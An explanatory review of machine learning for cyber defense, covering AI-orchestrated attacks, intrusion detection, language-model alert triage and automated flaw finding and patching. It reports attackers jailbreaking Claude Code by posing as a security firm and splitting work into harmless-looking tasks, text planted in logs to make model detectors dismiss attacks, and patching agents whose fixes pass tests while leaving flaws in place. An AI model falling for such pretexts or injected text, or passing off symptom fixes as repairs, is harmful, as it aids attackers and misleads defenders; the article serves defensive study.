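# Machine learning for cyber defense against AI-enabled attacks

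## The problem as posed in 2021

Machine learning (ML) for cyber defense uses systems that learn from data to protect computers against attack. These systems watch networks for intruders, look for mistakes in programs and write corrections. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, listed the subject among the open problems in AI safety. It asked ML researchers to build defenses against attacks that ML might one day automate. Attackers now automate such attacks, so the paper's reasoning can be checked against events, and some of it has held up much better than the rest.

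### One flaw, from coding error to repair

In an invented example, a programmer writes a small library (code that other programs can use) for opening photographs. Each photo file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving its length. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory and copies in as many bytes as the number specifies. The programmer forgot to check that the number is no larger than 256, so a file with a listed caption length of 5,000 bytes will overwrite the adjacent memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers, the people who look after the library, learn about it.

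For years nothing happens, because real captions are short. Then somebody tries fuzzing, which means running the library on millions of generated files, most of them nonsense, and watching for crashes. One file crashes the library every time. That file is a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real by reliably triggering it. A criminal and an honest finder would do the same work up to this point. The criminal would then build an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to carry out an attack, perhaps by running the criminal's commands on any computer that opens the photo. The honest finder would report the flaw to the maintainers instead.

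The honest finder follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainers privately and publishing the details only after a set time or a repair. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company Anthropic's effort to secure widely used software, the usual wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner. The maintainers repair the flaw with a patch, which here is a single line that adds the missing check. Even a patch this short takes time to write, test and release. Serious flaws that an Anthropic model found in 2026 took two weeks to patch on average.

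A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. A hospital might install an update the evening it is published, while a dentist's office might take eight months. The time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on an unpatched machine is called the exposure window. Until the office installs the patch, it depends on intrusion detection, which means watching network traffic, logs or program behavior for signs of an attack.

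### Two reasons to work on defense

Hendrycks and colleagues divide AI safety research into four areas. Robustness is about making models withstand adversaries and rare events, monitoring is about detecting hazards and misuse, and alignment is about the objectives that models pursue. Systemic safety covers hazards in the setting where an AI system operates. A sound model can still do harm if the computers around it are insecure or the institution in charge of it makes bad decisions. The paper proposes cyber defense to address insecure computers, and forecasting and advisory tools to address bad decisions.

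The first reason for working on cyber defense is that AI systems run on ordinary software. A self-driving truck with a faultless driving model still depends on an operating system and dozens of third-party libraries, which may include the photo library. Someone who takes over the truck's computer can steer the truck without touching the model, and then it hardly matters how well the model is aligned.

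The other half of this reason is that models can be stolen. A trained model is a set of files, and whoever copies the files has the model. The paper observes that some systems may be "private or unsuitable for proliferation" and will need secure computers. One example by May 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which Anthropic was holding back on the ground that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. All of this would hold even if no attacker used AI.

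The second reason does depend on a forecast. The paper argued that machine learning may raise the "accessibility, potency, success rate, scale, speed, and stealth" of attacks. It discussed accessibility most fully. Hacking takes specialized skill, but that skill would matter much less if people could fine-tune a leading model for hacking (train it further on that one task). The possible targets it named included power grids and valuable data.

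The list rests on an argument about cost. Defenders seldom make a break-in impossible; they try to make it cost more than it is worth. Suppose that breaking into the dentist's office takes a skilled person a week and that the records would sell for a few hundred dollars. Nobody bothers, so the office is safe even though someone could break in. Once a machine can do the same work for a few dollars, the office is no longer safe, although nothing there has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues make the general point that attackers may get the upper hand if they gain more options that take negligible effort. The cost of successful attack compared with successful defense is called the offense-defense balance.

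They also drew a comparison with attacks on ML models themselves, where attackers already had a large advantage. This comparison is less convincing than the cost argument, because neural networks can be easy to fool for reasons peculiar to them, and it is not obvious what that implies about a well-maintained operating system.

The paper called the severity of the risk "speculative". In support of its concern, it observed that neural networks were rapidly gaining the ability to write code and act on the outside world, and that very little deep learning research at the time dealt with security.

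### What the authors asked for

Some of the directions they named apply before any attack begins. Models could find flaws in code, such as the missing length check. Progress in generating and translating code suggested that models might also write the patch. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and repair flaws without human help.

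Other directions concern attacks under way. One is detecting intruders and impersonators, since a thief with a stolen password passes the login check but may not behave like the account's owner. Another is recognizing malicious programs. The idea was to train models on huge collections of binaries (programs in the form that machines execute and people can barely read) until they could spot disguised harmful code. A model could also learn how a given piece of software normally behaves and detect when it sends data over the network that it should not, as when a photo viewer contacts an unknown server at night.

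The most ambitious proposal was to predict the next phase of an attack. Intrusions usually unfold in stages, from scouting to entry to spreading through the network, so the early stages carry information about the later ones. The paper suggested judging such warnings by their lead time, their precision (the share of alarms that turn out to be real), their recall (the share of real attacks that raise an alarm) and how well the system explains itself. High precision is hard to reach because nearly all activity on a network is innocent. The paper also noted that attackers can change their behavior to slip past a neural network that looks for intruders or malware, which makes the detector itself a target.

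In their only sentence of advice on choosing among projects, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended "clearly defensive" techniques, because research on attack and research on defense may eventually show "less of a duality", or overlap, than before. Security researchers have long justified work on attacks by its use to defenders, who can only fix weaknesses that someone has found. The crash in the photo library, for example, was useful to both sides. If the overlap shrinks, a new attack technique will help attackers but teach defenders little, and this justification will no longer hold. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no separate argument that the overlap will shrink.

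The advice also fits poorly with one item on the paper's list, the flaw finder, because the flaws it finds are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. An intrusion detector gives an attacker little except something to practice against, and a patch-writing tool gives even less.

### From speculation to incidents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group trying to break into organizations with Claude Code, the company's tool for having the Claude model write and run programs. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four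 to six decision points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to exploitation. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, sending several requests a second at peak.

Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. They used mostly standard open-source tools. The account also comes from one company, which can see only the use of its own model. It is strong evidence that AI sped up the attacks and saved labor, but it provides almost no evidence that AI raised their success rate.

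The campaign is evidence against the premise about duality. To get Claude to cooperate, the attackers claimed to work for a security firm and presented the job as defensive testing, broken into tasks that each looked harmless. This could work because the individual tasks involved in testing a network are the same as those involved in attacking it. Anthropic defends the continued release of its models on similar grounds. It argues that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defense, and its own investigators used Claude to analyze the data from this case. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also describes AI cyber capabilities as "dual use". So far the overlap between offense and defense has not shrunk. The advice to favor clearly defensive work can still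 hold without its premise, and the case for it may even be stronger, because if most tools help both sides, researchers have more reason to choose the few that help attackers little.

AISI's tests show how fast the attacking side has advanced. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps together to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both ranges were easy targets because the networks were small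 and undefended, the model started with access already gained, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend.

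AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a stage. Even so, the price matters for the cost argument of 2021, because many targets that are not worth several days of an expert's time are worth $168.

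Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The European Commission, one of the victims, detected an attack on October 22 and later confirmed that it involved a publicly available AI tool. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). It also exposed names and email addresses of users of the Commission's EU Academy (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

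Of the six qualities on the 2021 list, speed and scale have the clearest support. The NCSC finds that the new attack tools work faster than humans without them, search exhaustively and are cheap to run in bulk. Accessibility has risen too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. The hacker used stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model, which is a small example of the theft described in the first reason. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the dangerous users were no longer set apart by technical skill but by orchestration, the ability to coordinate the AI's work. People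 who got caught may not be representative of those who did not, but this finding also suggests that accessibility has risen.

The potency of these attacks is doubtful. Those the NCSC describes exploited no new weaknesses, and it thinks good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, sees the danger in flaws that organizations have tolerated for too long. When he gave that warning in early November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI-assisted attacks could still have increased, since they can succeed by exploiting familiar weaknesses.

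The forecast about stealth has mostly not come true so far. The attack tools that the NCSC has seen are noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warns that later ones may be designed primarily for stealth. Anthropic has already found one espionage group with an AI workflow that automatically rebuilt the group's tools whenever a security product detected them.

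## Detecting attacks in progress

Suppose a criminal emails a malicious photo to the dentist's office, which has not yet installed the patch. When the receptionist opens it, the photo viewer starts a command shell (a program that carries out typed instructions). At 3 a.m. the computer sends patient files to a server it has never contacted before. Each step can leave a trace in the computer's logs, among a very large number of harmless entries.

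### From event to alarm

Detection starts with recording activity on computers. An operating system can log program starts, logins, file accesses and network connections, with each line giving the time, machine, user and action. If nobody has switched on the right log, no later step can make up for the missing records.

Software then examines the lines. The oldest method is to match them against signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as the address of a server that criminals have used before. Matching takes little computation and the reason for an alarm is clear, but a new attack has no signature yet. Language models can help make one available sooner. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turned written threat reports into candidate detection rules with 92 percent precision and 98 percent recall.

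A detector can also learn from labeled examples. Engineers turn each event into numbers called features, such as the bytes sent, the hour of day and how often the program has started a shell before. They train a model on past events labeled as attacks or harmless, and it learns to score new events. Such a model can catch variants that no signature covers if they resemble the attacks it trained on.

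Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of attacks. The model learns what is usual for each user, machine or program and scores how far a new event departs from that. It could catch an attacker's 3 a.m. upload even if nobody had seen that kind of attack before. It would also flag a dentist who works late before a holiday, and most unusual behavior is similarly harmless.

Language models can read log lines as text, without hand-made features, but a full log is too long for them to read reliably. *HIDBench* (2026), which tests models on logs from individual computers, first narrows the log to a window around the attack. The model then picks out a few telling events, such as suspicious commands, before it evaluates the rest.

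Whatever method produces the score, someone has to choose the threshold above which an alarm is raised. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The alarms go to a security operations center, a team that investigates each one and either closes it or acts on it, for instance by disconnecting a machine. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people with systems modeled on Google's public descriptions of its own. Each day, individual detectors produced 4,732 signals from about 420,000 events, and software combined those signals into 85 alerts.

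### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organization records 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so precision is about 1 percent.

In general,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious, here 1 in 100,000), *d* is the share of malicious events the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags. Because *b* is so small, *f* decides nearly everything. A perfect detection rate would add one true alarm a day. To reach 50 percent precision, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.001 percent.

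| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge a test, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each left ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, the same false-positive rate meant that 58 percent of alarms were real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach so low a false-positive rate, and expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would start to ignore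 all alarms.

One way to reduce false alarms is to judge events together. A photo viewer starting a shell, a connection to a new server and an upload at 3 a.m. are each weak evidence of an attack, but they are strong evidence when they occur on the same machine. Canale compared the share of attacks that detectors found when limited to ten false alarms a day. Signatures found none within that limit, and 73 percent without it, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. A detector that added up signals about the same person or machine, giving less weight to frequent signals, found 49 percent within the limit. A version that also used carefully tuned rules and treated accounts and devices as more suspicious when they were linked to suspicious ones found 71 percent.

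These are best-case numbers because the simulated company had complete logs and about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. Canale also tested the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had played the attackers. Signals for unfamiliar logins went off 32,000 times a day. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, only one alert caught any of the testers' activity.

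### Why laboratory scores mislead

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examined why so few organizations used machine learning to detect intrusions when researchers had published so many promising systems. The paper attributed this partly to machine learning being good at recognizing things similar to its training data, while anomaly detection has to find things that are not. It also pointed to the damage errors can cause, the lack of realistic data, the great variety of normal traffic, and a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is unusual and the analyst's need to know what it means. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp and colleagues, 2022) reviewed thirty papers from leading security conferences and found methodological mistakes in all of them, such as unrepresentative data and models that had learned accidental features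 of a dataset.

Malware detectors can still learn accidental features of their training data. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. It caught 99.9 percent of the malware while flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless files. But when the harmless files came from a family of programming tools missing from the training data, the network flagged 30 percent of them at its ordinary threshold, compared with 0.09 percent for familiar tools. It had largely learned how programs were built, which happened to correlate with whether they were malicious in that collection. A simpler model that used structural features of the files still performed well.

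Networks also change after training. In another of Canale's tests, a malware detector with a threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless files flagged 0.62 percent in one later month. Its usual accuracy score barely moved, so a team watching only that score would have missed a sixfold rise in false alarms.

Attackers deliberately change their methods. Canale wrote ten of the 26 simulated attack types only after tuning the detection rules. The complete system detected 88 percent of attacks of the older types but 17 percent of attacks of the new types. This is the closed-world problem described in 2010, and it matters more if AI makes it easy to vary attacks, as it did for the espionage group that automatically rebuilt its tools after each detection.

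The semantic gap is the obstacle that has changed most. A language model can look up who owns a machine, search the surrounding logs and explain what an unusual event probably means, which is much of an analyst's job.

### Language models as analysts

Models have done badly when they had no alarm to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events, allowing only 50 queries per hunt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8 percent of the events on average. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian, the security company behind the test, tried eleven models in all and that none passed. Stronger models have come out since the original test in April 2026, so the 3.8 percent figure may be out of date.

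Models do better when they have alarms to work from. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company and generated 589 test questions, each answerable by following a trail through 57 tables of logs and alerts. Models got full marks for a right answer and partial credit for finding steps along the way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 0.606 out of 1. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.26 in shorter runs, 0.21 when the researchers removed the alerts and 0.46 when they left only the alerts. This suggests that models still rely on conventional detectors, although the questions came from the alert tables, which favors that result. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, so it tests comprehension more than the ability to search for evidence.

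Precision, one of the four measures that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for attack warnings, needs particular care because it depends on the share of alerts that are real. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet sorted 100 alerts, half of them real. It correctly identified all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones, so its precision was 93 percent. If only one alert in 100 were real, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11 percent.

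Recall matters even more at this stage, since an attack may go unnoticed if the model closes its alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let it search the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organizing its work, and each missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. When a search returned nothing, the model usually closed the alert, as if an empty result proved that nothing had happened. Asking it to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones. The researchers then built a system that missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts. In this system, one copy of the model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, and closing an alert requires stronger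 evidence than passing it on.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The model did not have this information in advance, but a test with such a simple solution is weak evidence of how it would perform on harder cases.

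Canale tested a newer model, Gemini 4, on alerts from the simulated company. The model cut false alarms from 33 a day to 3 and raised precision from 57 to 88 percent, but it also closed every alert from 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. Limiting the model's authority worked better. In the full system, a fixed rule sent the most suspicious alerts straight to people, and the model could close others only if it reported high confidence. This system caught 61 percent of all attacks, with about six false alarms a day. The model missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, although it missed four in three further simulations.

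*REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, also puts recall first. It adjusts an AI agent using alerts from a working operations center and requires the agent to miss none of the high-risk alerts used for the adjustment. The agent met this requirement for all four kinds of alert tested, but it could still miss new attacks.

The strongest evidence about people working with such tools comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Bono calculates that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent judged malicious would find 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as analysts working alone. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 original emails, of which only 11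 were malicious. With 80 percent precision and recall, and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain was 3.1 times. Around four fifths of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared.

The trial also included malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed 46 percent of these, compared with 17 percent for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that having people check cleared emails is of little use, since they mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts who checked still caught just over half of the agent's misses, and those catches would be lost without the check. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) also named over-reliance as a central concern.

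Lead time gets much less attention in these evaluations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But Anthropic does not report how many honest transfers the model flagged or how many frauds it missed. In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. However, automatic responses contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, and 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit innocent activity. An attacker sending several requests a second can send thousands in the roughly 20 minutes that human review adds, so some automatic action seems hard to avoid. None of these evaluations tests the most ambitious idea of Hendrycks and colleagues,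 which is to predict an attack's next phase.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The models in Canale's tests never cited an event that was missing from the evidence they received, but omissions may be the bigger problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote together with a model could save effort and were easier to read. Explanations also have to be useful to someone in a hurry. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) mentions a tool for explaining AI decisions that analysts seldom used and that did not make them more accurate.

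When analysts choose how to use language models, they seem to pick modest tasks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarizes a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organization, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common purposes were understanding a command (31 percent) and writing or editing text (22 percent). GPT-4 is an old model, and analysts may trust newer ones with more demanding tasks.

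### Attacks on the detector

Logs record details that an intruder can choose, so an attacker can plant text in them to mislead a model that reads them. Canale found that direct commands to the model rarely worked, but plausible innocent explanations sometimes did. An automated attacker that could see the model's verdict and try again got a small Gemini model to dismiss 56 percent of the attacks it would otherwise have reported, and Gemini 4 to dismiss 17 percent. Telling the model to treat everything in the log as data did not solve the problem, because a false explanation is also data. In the complete system, all seven targeted attacks stayed visible because each also raised alerts that the planted text did not get closed. The sample is small, but the result supports using several independent sources of evidence and a fixed limit on what the model may close.

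Detectors also have ordinary software flaws. These can give an attacker a way in, because detectors have to open files and network traffic from strangers and often have broad access to the computers they protect. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed three high-severity flaws in ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, and two in Suricata, which inspects network traffic. The ClamAV flaws were arithmetic mistakes in code that unpacks compressed files, similar to the missing length check in the photo library. If the dentist's office installs a scanner because it is slow to patch its other software, it also has to keep the scanner patched.

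## Finding and repairing software flaws automatically

Detecting attacks matters less when the flaws attackers need have already been repaired. DARPA tested whether machines could make such repairs in its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), which used no language models. According to DARPA's *CGC*, seven cyber reasoning systems spent nearly twelve hours in the Las Vegas final attacking and defending purpose-built programs on an isolated network. Systems earned points for exploits that worked against their rivals, and lost points if their own patches broke a program or slowed it down. The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. Its chief executive, Brumley (2018), concluded in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that several techniques working together beat any single one. Mayhem found 67 percent of its flaws by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic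 execution, which calculates from the code what input would reach a given point. Often symbolic execution reached a promising stretch of code and the fuzzer then found the flaw there. Mayhem later came last in a contest against fourteen human teams, although it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), used real software and gave the teams access to language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the contest from the finalists' code, the organizers' database and discussions with the teams. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of the winning team.

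Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems worked through 53 projects based on open-source C and Java software, such as the data transfer tool curl. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change.

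A patch earned three to six points and a proof of vulnerability one or two, with more for early submissions. The organizers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that blocked only one crashing input could fail. A system could earn up to seven more points by correctly matching the proof, the patch and any outside report of the same flaw. It lost points for wrong matches, and part of its score if too many of its submissions were wrong.

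### From suspect code to tested patch

To search the photo library with the missing length check for flaws, one of these systems would first pick out suspect code. Language models and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, look for risky operations, such as copying as many bytes as a file specifies. If the task concerns a recent change, the system can focus on the changed lines and the code that depends on them.

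The system then needs an input that reaches the suspect code. A small program called a harness passes files to the library. A fuzzer starts from sample photos and alters them at random. Meanwhile, a language model reads the code and tries to build a suitable file directly, such as a valid photo with a stated caption length of 5,000. All the teams that generated inputs this way had the model write a Python script that produces the file. The fuzzer can start from the model's failed attempts, and the model can use the fuzzer's records of which code has run to find where those attempts stop short.

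When the library crashes, the system has to prove the flaw. It uses a version of the library with a sanitizer, a set of added checks that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. The system runs the file again to confirm the crash and discards duplicates. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each file once threw away valid proofs.

The next step is to find the cause of the crash. The crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the programmer's mistake. Four teams built a separate component for this step. A language model then writes a patch, using the code, the crash report and any failed earlier attempts. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when one produced a valid patch.

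Finally, the system rebuilds the library, checks that the crashing file no longer triggers the crash and, in most cases, runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model tries again. Two teams also briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for ways around the patch.

### What the contest showed

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had originally counted 70 planted flaws, which would make the shares 77 and 61 percent. In the semifinal a year earlier, 37 percent of the planted flaws were found and 25 percent were patched. When the contest ended, DARPA announced that the systems had also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days across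 ten projects and reported that the systems had patched 12 of these flaws.

DARPA also put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which is not the price of a repair. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, using 87 percent of its computing budget and 59 percent of its model budget. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, that would average $279 for each team's work on each project, so a "task" must be something smaller. Team Atlanta's spending alone comes to roughly $1,900 for each of the 55 planted or real flaws that the seven teams patched in total.

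Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the programs that contained planted flaws to see what language models had contributed. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that it missed. The fuzzer's random changes seldom work when a program first decompresses its input, for example, because almost any change makes the file invalid. A language model can read the decompression code and write a script that produces a valid file. One team used only parallel fuzzing and language models and still found several of the 22, which suggests that the models were responsible for much of the improvement. The systems had some help, since 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that pointed to a recent change.

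Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Reliability explains much of the gap. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw and then ran out of resources. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1 points, but only 14.2 for patches, because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Theori would have come second without a 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions.

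Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three. Reliability was also a problem in 2016. According to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*, Mayhem won even though it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the final. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to which technique works best.

### Patches that only stop the crash

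A bad patch can pass automatic tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the proofs of the planted flaws and had two people review every patch that passed the tests. Claude Code, a general programming agent, produced 53 passing patches, of which 20 (38 percent) were wrong. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialized for security patches, produced 57, of which 26 (46 percent) were wrong. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The best contest systems did better, with 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits's judged accurate.

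Many of the bad patches stopped the symptom without fixing the underlying flaw. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby.

The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler puts each one in its own slot. With 15 or more, it should pack them into a list and put the list in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine whether to read them from separate slots or from a list.

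One kind of assignment adds two extra arguments, so the compiler should start packing arguments into a list when the programmer writes 13. Because of a wrong number in the code, it started at 14. With exactly 13, the total was 15, so the virtual machine looked for a list that the compiler had not created. The virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the list's location, read memory it should not have accessed and crashed.

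The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The AI agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the slot held a list. This stopped the reported crash, and the patch passed the test. But other parts of the virtual machine that read arguments had no such check, so a similar assignment could still make them read the wrong memory. If the first loose argument was itself a list, it passed the new check, and the program treated it as the complete set of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer.

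Agents often patch code near the crash, even when the developers fixed the flaw elsewhere. In an existing set of 300 patching tasks, Shen and colleagues looked at 92 flaws that the developers had repaired in functions outside the crash report's list of active functions. In 64 percent of these cases, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a listed function and passed the test. Agents may also remember the developers' published patches, since about a quarter of the agents' patches in this set closely resembled them.

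PatchBench tries to prevent both shortcuts. Its 213 tasks use flaws whose proper repair lies away from the crash. It moves these flaws into newer versions of the code and alters them so that a memorized patch will not fit. The tests use many crashing inputs and also check that the program still gives the right output for harmless ones. PatchBench evaluated eleven agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's contest. The three best agents blocked the original crashing input in more than 97 percent of tasks. Their success rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the tests included the other crashing inputs, and to about 50 percent with the checks on normal behavior. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. The flaws are harder than average by design, but the drop also shows that stopping one crash is weak evidence that a patch repairs the flaw.

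### The Linux run and the FLAWED study

In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that let a user with limited access take full control of a computer. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes a pipeline much like those in DARPA's contest. Scout agents chose code to audit, and analyst agents flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents reproduced the flaws in isolated virtual machines. Other agents then tested whether the flaws were exploitable and drafted patches for people to review.

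OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the system validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system began with 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI traced to 948 distinct flaws. The cost came to $1,279 per flaw, compared with roughly $3,100 in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for about $514,000.

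This is very strong evidence about finding flaws, because a working exploit leaves little doubt that a flaw is real. It is much weaker evidence about repairing them. The system only proposed patches, although Leong writes that it "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. After the ten-day run, the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, some of which the Linux developers had produced independently.

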